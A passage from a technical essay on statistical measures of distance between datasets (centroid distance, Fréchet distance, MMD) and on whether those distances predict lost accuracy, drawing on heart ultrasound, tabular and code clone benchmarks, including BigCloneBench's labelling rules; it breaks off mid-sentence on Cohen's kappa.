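A centroid distance of 2.8 is hard to interpret on its own. One option is to divide it by the datasets' spread, such as the root-mean-square distance of the examples from their own centroid. In the 768-dimensional example, the spread is √768 ≈ 27.7, so the noise of 2.8 becomes 0.1. For two samples from the same distribution, this ratio is about √(1/n_A + 1/n_B), whatever the units or number of dimensions.

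The ratio can be small even when datasets differ greatly. Suppose two datasets have bell-shaped distributions with unit variance in all 768 dimensions and differ only in one, where their means are 4 apart. The ratio is 4/27.7 = 0.14, but a classifier that used only this dimension would identify the source 98% of the time. The other 767 dimensions add to the spread without helping to tell the datasets apart.

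Another reference is the distance between the centroids of two random halves of one dataset. Each half should be as large as the samples in the main comparison, because centroids of smaller samples tend to be further apart. In the 768-dimensional example, splitting a dataset of 200 gives two halves of 100 whose centroids would be 3.9 apart, further than those of two full samples from the same distribution.

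A permutation test keeps the sizes the same automatically. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) notes that it can calibrate any measure of the difference between two samples, so it works for centroid distance:

1. Measure the distance between the two datasets.
2. Pool the examples and shuffle their dataset labels, keeping the original numbers from each dataset.
3. Measure the distance between the two shuffled groups.
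4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Count how many shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

The result is the p-value. According to *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022), researchers usually shuffle between 100 and 1,000 times.

*Benchmarking Synthetic Tabular Data* (Sidorenko, Platzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the company MOSTLY AI that checks whether artificial records resemble the real ones used to generate them. The tool writes each record as a string, embeds it with the same MiniLM model, and compares the centroids of the artificial and real records by cosine similarity. The reference is the similarity between the training records and held-out real records, which the generator never received. Good artificial data should be about as similar to the training records as the held-out records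 are.

Sidorenko and colleagues report the ratio of the two similarities, which can make a large difference look small. If the reference similarity is 0.999 and the artificial data's similarity is 0.990, the ratio is 0.991, but the artificial data's cosine distance is ten times as large (0.010 versus 0.001). Their tool also trains a classifier to distinguish artificial from real records, which can reveal differences that don't shift the centroids.

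A reference can also show how much error to expect at a given distance. In *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) needed to correct an estimate of how much a model reveals about its training data when the comparison data came from a different distribution. They divided the comparison data into slices along the direction in which the two datasets differ, then fitted their method on one slice and tested it on another, where the right answer was known. They repeated this for slices at different distances to measure how the error grew, and used the result to estimate the error at the actual distance between the datasets.

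### Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance compares covariance as well as the centroids. Covariance describes how much the examples vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The squared distance is

F² = ‖c_A − c_B‖² + Tr[Σ_A + Σ_B − 2(Σ_A Σ_B)^(1/2)],

where Σ_A and Σ_B are the covariance matrices and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In one dimension, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For the datasets at ±1 and ±10, which have the same mean, F² is (10 − 1)² = 81, so the distance is 9.

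The covariance matrix of 768-dimensional embeddings has 295,296 different entries, so a few hundred examples estimate it poorly. The Fréchet distance also misses any difference that leaves both the mean and the covariance unchanged. In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) give the example of a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The Fréchet distance between them is 0, even though the Laplace distribution has more examples both close to the mean and far from it.

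### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect any difference between two distributions, given enough data and a suitable kernel. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that measures the similarity of two examples. For samples x from one dataset and y from the other,

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y).

The first two averages measure similarity within each dataset, and the last measures similarity across the two. If both datasets come from the same distribution, examples are on average as similar across datasets as within them, so the terms cancel except for sampling noise.

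Gretton and colleagues show that MMD is a distance between centroids. A kernel implicitly turns each example into a new, usually much longer vector, and MMD is the distance between the two datasets' average vectors. If the kernel is the dot product x·y, the vectors do not change and MMD is the Euclidean centroid distance.

A common alternative is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

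where the bandwidth σ determines how close two examples must be to count as similar. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Datasets A and B have a centroid distance of 0 but a nonzero MMD. The squared distance between two examples in the same dataset is 0 or 1.44, each half the time, and between examples in different datasets it is always 0.72. With σ = 0.6, the average similarity is (1 + e⁻²)/2 = 0.568 within each dataset and e⁻¹ = 0.368 between them. MMD² is therefore 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40.

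MMD depends heavily on the kernel bandwidth σ. With σ = 10, the same two datasets have an MMD² of only 0.000013. For a very wide Gaussian kernel, MMD² is approximately the squared centroid distance divided by σ², so it misses the same differences as the centroid distance.

Researchers often set σ to the median distance between examples. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) calls the Gaussian kernel with this bandwidth the most popular choice, and cites a finding by Ramdas and colleagues that wider kernels detect differences equally well. This can't hold for every difference. With σ = 10 and 100 examples from each of A and B, sampling noise would add about 0.00007 to MMD², five times as much as the real difference, so a test would usually miss it.

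Researchers can instead choose the kernel that best separates the two datasets. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) explains that they must choose the kernel on one part of the data and run the test on the other. Otherwise the kernel would fit chance differences between the samples.

### Why a significant MMD says little about size

Anuyah and colleagues compared each pair of sources with an MMD permutation test, which follows the same five steps as the test for centroid distance. All three pairs had a p-value of 0.002997 after Holm correction, which adjusts for the number of tests. With three tests, the correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any adjusted value that is below the previous one to match it.

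The three identical values are almost certainly the lowest the test could give. If none of 1,000 shuffles produces an MMD as large as the real one, the p-value is 1/1,001, and multiplying by 3 gives 0.002997. The values are therefore strong evidence that every pair differs, but they don't show which pair differs most. More shuffles would only lower the minimum.

The p-value also depends on the number of examples. Gretton and colleagues prove that the smallest MMD their test can detect shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. With 100 times as much data, the test can detect a difference one tenth as large. A large enough sample would make even a trivial difference in formatting statistically significant.

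The test also treats examples as independent, but CondRelBench has several paragraphs from many of its papers, and its synthetic paragraphs come from shared templates. A better test would keep paragraphs from the same paper or template together when shuffling. This would probably not change the conclusion for sources this different, but it could for two sets of similar papers.

Reporting MMD itself would help only if readers also knew the kernel. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that doubling a kernel doubles MMD², so a higher value may reflect only the kernel's scale. Anuyah and colleagues report neither the MMD values nor the kernel.

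The formula they give also includes the similarity of each example to itself, which raises MMD² even for samples from the same distribution. With 200 examples in each sample, a Gaussian kernel and an average similarity of 0.5, the increase is about 0.005. This doesn't bias the permutation test, since the shuffled values rise too. Gretton and colleagues provide a version without these self-comparisons for reporting the size of the difference. It averages zero when the distributions are the same, so it is sometimes negative.

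For a sense of scale, one could measure MMD between random groups of PubMed papers and between pairs of Reddit forums, using the same kernel and sample sizes. If PubMed and Reddit were only slightly further apart than two forums, the difference between the sources would be about as large as an ordinary change of topic.

### The choice of embedding model

All these distances depend on the embedding model as well as the data, so a different model would give different centroids, spreads and MMD values for the same texts. The embedding models used by Jääsaari and colleagues produce between 200 and 2,048 numbers per input, and not all of their embeddings have length 1. A Euclidean distance of 0.5 from one model therefore can't be compared with 0.5 from another.

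Dividing by spread removes the difference in units, but not the difference in what the models represent. A model that mainly captures topic would probably place the prostate cancer posts on Reddit close to the PubMed papers, while one that mainly captures style might place them closer to the other Reddit posts. Neither placement would be wrong, because the models measure different kinds of similarity.

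The embeddings may also leave out part of a text, because MiniLM cuts off anything beyond 256 word pieces (short words or parts of words), according to Hugging Face. The embedding of a long Reddit post would reflect only its beginning, while a model in the benchmark has to find claims anywhere in the post. Two datasets could then have similar embeddings only because their texts begin alike.

Anuyah and colleagues used only MiniLM. The sources would probably also differ with most other models, because medical papers and Reddit posts are so different. The order of the sources by spread is less certain to hold. Repeating the calculation with a few other models, including one that can process whole posts, would show whether Reddit is still the most varied source.

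## Whether distance between heart ultrasound datasets predicts lost accuracy

A distance between two datasets is useful for benchmarking only if larger distances go with larger changes in models' scores. *Wireless Dataset Similarity* (2026) judges distance measures for radio data by how well they correlate with the performance of models trained on one dataset and tested on another. In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) ran a detailed test of this kind on six datasets of heart ultrasound images.

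### What models lost between datasets

The task is to outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The Dice score measures how well a model's outline overlaps with an expert's. If A and B are the sets of pixels inside the two outlines,

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

Elyasi and colleagues used six heart ultrasound datasets, ranging from 200 images (Consensus) to 20,060 (EchoNet-Dynamic). They trained a separate U-Net, a standard network for outlining objects, on each dataset except Consensus, which has only test images, and tested each model on all six. They also trained one model on all five training sets together.

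| Trained on | Unity | Consensus | CAMUS | EchoNet-Dynamic | EchoNet-Pediatric | HMC-QU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| CAMUS | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| EchoNet-Dynamic | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| EchoNet-Pediatric | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| HMC-QU | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
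| All five | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The five single-dataset models lost an average of 0.15 when tested on another dataset. The Unity model lost nothing on Consensus, while the CAMUS model lost between 0.24 and 0.42 on every other dataset. The loss also depended on the direction of transfer. The CAMUS model lost 0.42 on EchoNet-Dynamic, but the EchoNet-Dynamic model lost only 0.14 on CAMUS. A distance that is the same in both directions, such as centroid distance or MMD, can't predict both losses.

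The researchers got these scores after making the images more alike. They blacked out everything outside the fan-shaped ultrasound picture, cropped each image to the fan and resized it without stretching. These steps raised the HMC-QU model's score on EchoNet-Dynamic from 0.30 to 0.78. They made a few transfers slightly worse, such as CAMUS to EchoNet-Dynamic, which fell from 0.54 to 0.51. But much of the apparent difference between some datasets was only in how the images were framed.

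### Predicting the loss from image features

Elyasi and colleagues described the images with 554 features, covering brightness, texture, edges, and the shape and position of the ventricle. For each test image, they calculated how many standard deviations each feature was from its mean in the model's training dataset, and how far the image was from its nearest neighbours in that dataset. They then used regression models to predict how much the model's Dice score would drop on that image, based on these distances and facts about the training dataset such as its size.

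The researchers tested the predictions in three ways, each time leaving some transfers out of the fitting. R² is the share of the variation in losses that the predictions explain.

| Left out of the fitting | R² | Average error in Dice |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of training and test datasets | 0.61 | 0.082 |
| All transfers to one test dataset | 0.61 | 0.081 |
| All transfers from one training dataset | 0.48 | 0.095 |

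The losses were therefore partly predictable, but an average prediction error of 0.08 to 0.10 is large compared with an average loss of 0.15. Some of these single-image errors would cancel out in a dataset's average, but predictions for transfers involving CAMUS were systematically too low, and averaging would not remove that bias.

The last row of the table matters most for benchmarking. Each training dataset produced one model, so leaving out a training dataset also means predicting the losses of a model that was not used to fit the regression. That was the hardest of the three tests. The paper's 95% interval for the best R², 0.60 to 0.62, is far too narrow to reflect the uncertainty from having only six datasets.

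Elyasi and colleagues measured each predictor's importance by shuffling its values and checking how much worse the predictions became. For the best regression model, the most important predictor was a texture measure that is high when the ventricle contains long runs of the same grey, followed by two other texture measures and the ventricle's horizontal position. In another ranking in the paper, the distance to the nearest training images came first and the ventricle's position second. The exact order means little because many of the predictors overlap, but position ranks high in both lists. Overall brightness and contrast mattered much less, since normalising them hardly changed R².

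Telling the datasets apart didn't help predict the loss of accuracy. A dataset classifier using the image features reached a balanced accuracy of 97% (the average of its accuracies on the six datasets). But adding its outputs to the other predictors lowered R² from 0.63 to 0.61.

Calculating the ventricle features also requires an outline of the ventricle in every test image, and anyone who has expert outlines can calculate the Dice score directly. Without the ventricle and fan features, R² was between 0.42 and 0.48, which is a better guide to what is possible with unlabelled images.

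### One dataset behind most of the correlation

Elyasi and colleagues also compared whole datasets. For each of the 15 pairs, they averaged the Dice scores in the two directions when both existed. They then correlated these averages with five distance measures, including MMD; a Wasserstein distance (how far one dataset's values must move to match the other's, averaged over features); and central moment discrepancy (CMD), which compares means, variances and higher moments.

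They calculated each distance on six versions of the image features and on two kinds of embedding, one from the U-Nets and the other from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. The next table shows the best distance measure for three of these eight inputs, with and without CAMUS. R² measures how accurate the predictions are for a pair left out of the fitting, and a negative value means that guessing the average would have been better.

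| Data and distance | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, no CAMUS | R², all pairs | R², no CAMUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net embeddings, Wasserstein | −0.94 | −0.77 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Autoencoder embeddings, Wasserstein | −0.83 | −0.53 | 0.59 | −0.16 |
| Whole-image features, CMD | −0.85 | 0.00 | 0.64 | −0.64 |

CAMUS accounts for much of the −0.94 correlation between U-Net embedding distance and Dice score. The five pairs that include CAMUS have the five lowest scores, and removing them cuts the standard deviation of the scores from 0.093 to 0.052. A narrower range weakens a correlation even if the distance predicts the scores just as precisely. The scatter around the fitted line is about 0.093 × √(1 − 0.94²) = 0.032. With the same scatter and the narrower range, the correlation would be about −√(1 − 0.032²/0.052²) = −0.79, close to the −0.77 that the researchers found. So this distance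 was about as precise without CAMUS. The other two distances mostly separated CAMUS from the rest and did little to predict differences among the remaining five datasets.

The choice of distance measure also mattered. On the U-Net embeddings, R² was 0.85 with the Wasserstein distance and −0.32 with CMD. Eight sets of features and five measures gave 40 combinations. The best of 40 on only 15 pairs of datasets will usually look better than it would on new data. The pairs also share datasets, so they provide less evidence than 15 independent pairs would. Elyasi and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

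### Nine tabular tasks

In *TABMF*, Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026) report even higher correlations for tabular data. Their TabMF networks turn a whole labelled dataset into one embedding. They used nine tasks from TableShift, a benchmark that tests models both on the population they were trained on and on a different one. For each task, they measured the cosine distance between the embeddings of the two test sets and compared it with the drop in accuracy, averaged over many models. The rank correlation was 0.933 for one version of TabMF and 0.917 for the other.

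With nine tasks, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [9 × (9² − 1)] = 1 − Σd²/120,

where d is the difference between a task's rank by distance and its rank by accuracy drop. The sum Σd² is therefore 8 for the first version and 10 for the second. Swapping two neighbouring tasks in a perfect ranking adds 2, so the gap between the versions amounts to one such swap.

A rough 95% interval comes from transforming the correlation to

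z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)],

which has a standard error of about √[(1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)]. For ρ = 0.933 and n = 9, z is 1.68 and its standard error is 0.49. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from 0.62 to 0.99. For 0.917, the interval is 0.55 to 0.99. The approximation is crude for so few tasks, but it shows that the true relation could be anywhere from moderate to almost perfect. The best competing method had a correlation of 0.850, with an interval of 0.31 to 0.98, and Kamel and colleagues don't claim that the difference is real.

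Accuracy also dropped very unevenly, by 35 and 28 points on two tasks but by 1.9 to 4.9 points on the five tasks with the smallest drops. Among those five, a change of less than half a point could swap two ranks. A high rank correlation also doesn't show how many points of accuracy a model loses at a given distance.

TabMF uses the labels as well as the inputs, so its distances can reflect changes in the labelling rule that other distances miss. But it needs labels for both datasets, and anyone who has those labels can test the models directly.

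### Earlier evidence from the visual cortex

Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, used far more data and found a weaker relation between distance and lost accuracy. They recorded how neurons in seven monkeys responded to 8,233 images over 109 sessions, and trained models to predict the responses from image embeddings. They tested the models on images held out by brightness, contrast or colour. In the worst case, a model kept only 20% of its usual performance.

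Their distance measure is the average cosine distance from each test image to its most similar training image. Its rank correlation with performance was −0.49 when they built test sets at different distances from the training images, and −0.45 when they held out images by brightness, contrast or colour. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in ranks (0.49² = 0.24).

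The nearest-neighbour distance still predicted performance better than MMD or a dataset classifier did. One likely reason is that it depends on which dataset is used for training, while MMD does not. If a model trains on equal numbers of animal and beach pictures and is tested only on beaches, MMD is large because half of the training data has no counterpart in the test set. But every test image has a close neighbour in the training data, so the model should do well. If the model trains only on beaches and is tested on both, MMD is the same, but the animal pictures are far from any training image. This difference could also help explain why CAMUS was a poor training set, since its images all came from one centre, one scanner model and one probe.

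Nearest-neighbour distance has also correlated with error in models whose inputs are whole datasets. *MIST* (2025) presents networks that estimate how strongly two variables depend on each other. The average distance from a new dataset to its ten nearest training datasets had a rank correlation of about 0.68 with the networks' squared error.

### Why distance and loss can diverge

The distance between two datasets includes every difference between them, but only the differences that affect a model's predictions change its score. For example, suppose a model outputs the sum of its inputs weighted by w. Moving an example by δ changes the output by w·δ, so if δ is at right angles to w, the output stays the same however large the distance ‖δ‖ is.

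For example, suppose a classifier uses only the first of two features. On that feature, the two classes form bell curves centred at −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. The classifier is right 84% of the time. If a second dataset differs only by adding 10 to the second feature, accuracy remains 84%. If it instead adds 1 to the first feature, half of the lower class crosses the threshold and accuracy falls to 74%, even though this shift is a tenth as large. A classifier that used only the second feature would be affected by the larger shift but not the smaller one.

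Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) found something similar with real data in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, which tested models that look for security flaws in code. Code with flaws disclosed later than those in the training data was furthest from the training data, but code from unfamiliar projects caused the largest loss of accuracy. Closeness can also cause errors. The test data included repaired functions, which differ from the flawed originals by only a few lines. The models wrongly flagged 58.8% of the repaired functions that were closest to flawed training examples, compared with 9.4% of those that were least close.

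The relation can even reverse. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) examined AI-text detectors trained on ChatGPT's output. The detectors tended to lose less AUROC on language models whose text was further from ChatGPT's, by all three of the study's distance measures. Perhaps such text is also further from human writing, which would make it easier to detect.

Models also differ in how much performance they lose over the same distance. *CaliPPer* (2026), a method for models that predict which molecules bind to each other, therefore calculates a slope for each model, which is the expected change in performance per unit of distance. Two models can have the same correlation between distance and performance even though one loses twice as much performance per unit of distance.

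### Why a distance cannot correct a score

If one team reports a Dice score on CAMUS and another reports one on EchoNet-Dynamic, no fixed correction based on the distance between the datasets can make the scores comparable, because the right correction depends on the model. The CAMUS model scores 0.42 lower on EchoNet-Dynamic than on CAMUS, the HMC-QU model scores 0.15 higher, and the model trained on all five datasets scores about the same on both. The distance between the two test sets is the same in all three cases.

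Most of the evidence also concerns the distance from a model's training data to a test set, but comparing benchmarks involves two test sets. A model may have trained on data like one of them, both or neither. If its developers haven't published the training data, outsiders can't measure the distances that matter most, which are those from the training data to each test set.

Even a relation that holds well on average would be too imprecise for correcting the scores of closely matched models. For the U-Net embeddings, an R² of 0.85 means a typical error of 0.093 × √0.15 = 0.036 in Dice. A correction with that much error could easily reverse the order of two models whose scores differ by 0.02.

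A large distance is still a good reason to distrust a score. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, measure each new image's average distance to its 25 nearest training images, using the model's own embeddings. They flag the image if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for ordinary validation images. To estimate accuracy without labels, they count flagged images as errors and judge the rest by the model's confidence. Across 13 tasks, this reduced estimation error by a median of 27% compared with the best earlier method. The check can't detect a harmful shift that leaves images close to the training data.

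### What a local calibration would need

To predict lost accuracy from the distance between datasets, researchers would have to measure how the two are related for their own model and kind of data. In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) collected suitable data from an underwater camera in a Swiss lake. They labelled up to 1,000 images from each of ten days not in the original dataset. One network's accuracy fell from 92% on the original test set to 77% on the new days, although the camera and its position were the same. The researchers divided each model's drop in performance by the distance between the datasets to calculate the model's sensitivity to the shift.

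Calibrating distance against lost accuracy requires labelled data from several datasets that differ in the same way as the one of interest. Roschewitz and Glocker warn that a relation fitted to artificially corrupted images may not hold for natural differences, such as a change in population. The datasets should also span the distance of interest, because a line fitted to small shifts may be wrong for large ones. Researchers should compute all distances with the same embedding model and similar sample sizes, after removing any effect of class balance. They should then leave out one whole dataset at a time and check how well a relation fitted to the others predicts its lost accuracy.

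Even ten datasets would give only a rough prediction. If their losses scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of three points, the 95% prediction interval for a new dataset extends at least seven points either side of the predicted loss (2.31 × 3 × √1.1 = 7.3). Researchers would also have to repeat the calibration for every model. That may be worthwhile for monitoring a model on new, unlabelled data. When both benchmarks have labels and the models are available, running each model on both is simpler and more accurate.

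## Different labelling rules in code clone datasets

Distances between inputs can't reveal a difference in the labelling rule, p(y|x). In code clone detection, for example, the task is to decide whether two pieces of code are copies of each other or do the same thing, and datasets define "the same thing" differently.

Researchers distinguish four types of clone. Type 1 clones differ only in layout and comments, and Type 2 clones also differ in names and fixed values. Type 3 clones have whole statements added, changed or removed. Type 4 clones do the same thing with dissimilar code.

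### How BigCloneBench got its labels

BigCloneBench is a large collection of labelled pairs of Java methods from 25,000 open-source projects. Svajlenko, Islam and colleagues, in *Towards a Big Data Curated Benchmark of Inter-Project Code Clones* (2014), describe how they built it:

1. They chose a common function, such as bubble sort, wrote down the minimum steps that code must perform to count as an example, and collected sample code.
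2. They searched 24 million methods for patterns typical of that function. For bubble sort, this gave 551 candidates.
3. A judge read each candidate and decided whether it met the description. For bubble sort, 163 did and 388 did not.
4. A program paired the methods. Any two methods that met the description became a clone pair, and each sample paired with each rejected candidate became a non-clone pair.

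With s samples, p accepted methods and f rejected ones, step 4 creates (s + p)(s + p − 1)/2 clone pairs and s × f non-clone pairs. The 14 bubble sort samples and 163 accepted methods give 177 × 176 / 2 = 15,576 clone pairs.

Three judges spent 216 hours on about 60,000 methods across ten functions, or 13 seconds per method. Each function had one judge. Their judgements produced 6.2 million clone pairs and 259,000 non-clone pairs. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) points out that nobody inspected the pairs individually.

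Svajlenko and colleagues then replaced all names and values with placeholders and sorted the clone pairs by the percentage of lines the two methods have in common. They put all pairs below 50% into one "weak" category because researchers disagree about where Type 3 ends and Type 4 begins.

| Category | Lines in common | Clone pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | All | 16,168 | 0.3% |
| Type 2 | All, ignoring names and values | 3,733 | 0.1% |
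| Strong Type 3 | 70% or more | 11,286 | 0.2% |
| Moderate Type 3 | 50–70% | 53,880 | 0.9% |
| Weak Type 3 or Type 4 | Under 50% | 6,079,886 | 98.6% |

### Weak clones as a test of meaning

*BigCloneBench Considered Harmful for Machine Learning* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2022) describes the benchmark as mainly a way to measure the recall of clone detection tools. Researchers later used it to train and test models meant to recognise what code does. Svajlenko and colleagues had encouraged this by calling it "ideal for evaluating semantic clone detectors", when they knew of no other benchmark for the purpose. *MAGNET* (2025), which presents a neural clone detector, still calls BigCloneBench well suited to semantic clones because most of its pairs are in the weak category.

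The labels are also least reliable in the weak category. If two methods share 90% of their lines, the overlap itself is evidence that they are clones. If they share 20%, the only evidence is that both met the same description, and a method can meet it while also doing other things. For example, one method might copy a file and delete the original, while another copies a file and emails it. They are clones under BigCloneBench's rule because both copy a file, but not under a rule that requires them to do the same thing overall.

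Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul read a sample of weak pairs and judged 86% of them to be false clones. In a larger check in 2025, they found that 93% of 406 random weak pairs did not have similar functionality. If that share holds for the whole category, about 5.7 million of the 6.2 million clone labels are wrong for semantic clone detection. They also reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench and found that 139 used it to evaluate semantic clone detection, so the results of those 139 papers may be unreliable. They still consider the benchmark valid for its original purpose of testing detectors on Types 1 to 3.

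The 93% figure mostly reflects methods that copy a file. They account for 78% of the weak pairs, so a random sample of 406 pairs would include about 316 of this kind. The figure could be quite different for bubble sort, because methods that implement it have less room for other behaviour.

Running the code gives similar results to reading it. To get reliable labels for pairs of Java methods, Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CodeWalk*, ran both methods in each pair on the same inputs and compared the outputs. In most of the BigCloneBench clone pairs they sampled, the two methods behaved differently, so they did not use the dataset.

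The term "mislabelled" is therefore only partly accurate. A judge who accepted two file-copying methods as clones may have applied the benchmark's rule correctly, but the labels become wrong when someone uses them to answer a different question.

### Embeddings and thresholds

The 2025 check also compared labels with embeddings. The researchers used seven embedding models to measure the similarity of code pairs in BigCloneBench and six other datasets, and tested how well similarity matched the labels. They used F1, AUROC and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC),

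MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and TN are the numbers of correctly labelled clones and non-clones, and FP and FN are the numbers of false alarms and missed clones. MCC is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing.

The researchers acknowledge that low agreement with embeddings doesn't prove that labels are wrong. The dataset may contain harder pairs, or its labels may describe a different concept from the one the embeddings capture. Someone has to examine the pairs to distinguish these explanations.

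Unreliable labels also affect the choice of threshold. Suppose half of the pairs in a dataset are labelled as clones, but the labels are unrelated to similarity. A threshold that flags half of the pairs gives 50% precision and 50% recall, so F1 is 0.50. A threshold low enough to flag every pair gives an F1 of 0.67, so tuning for F1 would select the lower threshold. On another dataset where 10% of pairs are clones, flagging every pair gives an F1 of 0.18.

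Versions of BigCloneBench also differ in class balance. In the original, 96% of the labelled pairs are clones, so predicting that every pair is a clone gives an F1 of 0.98. *MAGNET* uses a version with 336,498 clone pairs and 947,020 non-clone pairs, where the same prediction gives 0.42. Two F1 scores on "BigCloneBench" may therefore not be comparable even if the labelling rules match.

### Identical inputs with different labels

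No test on a dataset's inputs can detect a difference in labelling rules. For example, suppose datasets A and B contain the same 100 pairs of sorting methods. A labels two methods as clones if they use the same algorithm, while B labels them as clones if they always give the same output for the same input.

| Pairs | Same algorithm | Same output | Label in A | Label in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Yes | Clone | Clone |
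| 10 | Yes | No | Clone | Non-clone |
| 10 | No | Yes | Non-clone | Clone |
| 40 | No | No | Non-clone | Non-clone |

Two bubble sorts, one ascending and one descending, belong in the second row. A bubble sort and a quicksort that both sort in ascending order belong in the third.

Half of the pairs in each dataset are clones, so the class balance is the same. The embeddings are also the same, so the points on a t-SNE or UMAP plot coincide, and the centroid distance and MMD are both 0. A dataset classifier that receives only the code can't do better than 50% accuracy.

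Suppose dataset A labels two programs as clones if they use the same algorithm, and dataset B does so if their outputs match. On B, a model that perfectly predicts whether outputs match scores 100%, while a model that perfectly recognises algorithms scores 80%. On A, the scores are reversed. If two teams each test one of these models on B, the 20-point gap reflects what each model was built to detect.

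Nguyen and colleagues reach the same conclusion about monitoring deployed models. A change in p(y|x) that leaves the inputs unchanged is "invisible in principle, however harmful" to a method that examines only inputs. In their experiments, such changes destroyed a model's accuracy while the detection rate stayed at baseline.

A dataset classifier that also receives the labels can detect the difference, but only from the 20 pairs in the middle rows. It can only guess for the other 80, so its best possible accuracy is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. The centroids of the clone pairs may also differ between A and B, because the two sets of clones contain different code. But with real datasets, such a difference could equally come from different content rather than different labelling rules.

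### Five language models on two datasets

Running one fixed model on both datasets is a more direct test. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models, without fine-tuning them, on BigCloneBench and CodeNet. CodeNet is a collection of solutions to programming contest problems, and two accepted solutions to the same problem count as clones.

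They drew 700 clone pairs and 700 non-clone pairs from each source. They also matched the samples on how similar the code in each pair was, measured by the share of symbols that must change to turn one piece of code into the other. Differences in scores therefore cannot be explained by class balance or this kind of similarity.

The next table shows F1 for two of their four prompts. The first asks whether the two programs solve identical problems with the same inputs and outputs. The second asks whether they are clones, without defining "clone". The BigCloneBench scores are calculated from the reported differences.

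| Model | CodeNet, "same inputs and outputs" | BigCloneBench, "same inputs and outputs" | CodeNet, "clones" | BigCloneBench, "clones" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

Every model scored lower on BigCloneBench with every prompt. Llama 3.1's scores dropped the least on average, but its score of 0.68 with the second prompt is about what a program would get by calling every pair a clone (0.67).

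Zhu and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on contest code does not carry over to open-source software, and note that contest data has clearer labels. Real-world code may well be harder, because a method often calls other code that isn't in the model's input. But the results for o3-mini suggest that the labelling rule matters too. Its scores on CodeNet were nearly the same with both prompts, but on BigCloneBench its F1 was 0.22 with the prompt about identical behaviour and 0.53 with the vaguer one. The same BigCloneBench pairs were used both times, so the difference comes from the prompt, not the code.

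In a second pair of samples, Zhu and colleagues measured recall at each level of similarity. Among the 420 clone pairs below 60% similarity, o3-mini found about 88% in CodeNet and 4% in BigCloneBench, even with its best prompt at each level. If the two pieces of code in 93% of weak clone pairs do different things, a perfect judge of behaviour would accept only about 7% of those pairs. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured similarity differently, but most of o3-mini's "missed clones" could be correct answers to the question it received.

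### Checks that reach the labels

The cheapest check is to compare the written rules, including how each dataset's developers chose the non-clones.

| Dataset | Two pieces of code are clones if | Non-clones |
|---|---|---|
| BigCloneBench | Both perform the minimum steps of one function | A sample of the function and a rejected candidate |
| CodeNet, as used by Zhu and colleagues | Both are accepted solutions to one contest problem | Solutions to different problems |
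| SemanticCloneBench | Both are correct answers to one Stack Overflow question | Pairs that researchers added later |
| FEMPD | Reviewers judge that they behave the same | Reviewers judge that they do not |

*Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (2025) describes the SemanticCloneBench rule. Even under the contest rule, two programs labelled as clones can behave differently. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a problem promises a single line of input, the contest will accept both a solution that handles only one line and a solution that also handles several. A model that answers "no" because of this difference gets the pair wrong.

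Written rules don't show how often they lead to different labels. To measure that, researchers can draw pairs from both datasets, hide the original labels, and have at least two people label every pair under each rule. Cohen's kappa then corrects the agreement between the rules for chance,

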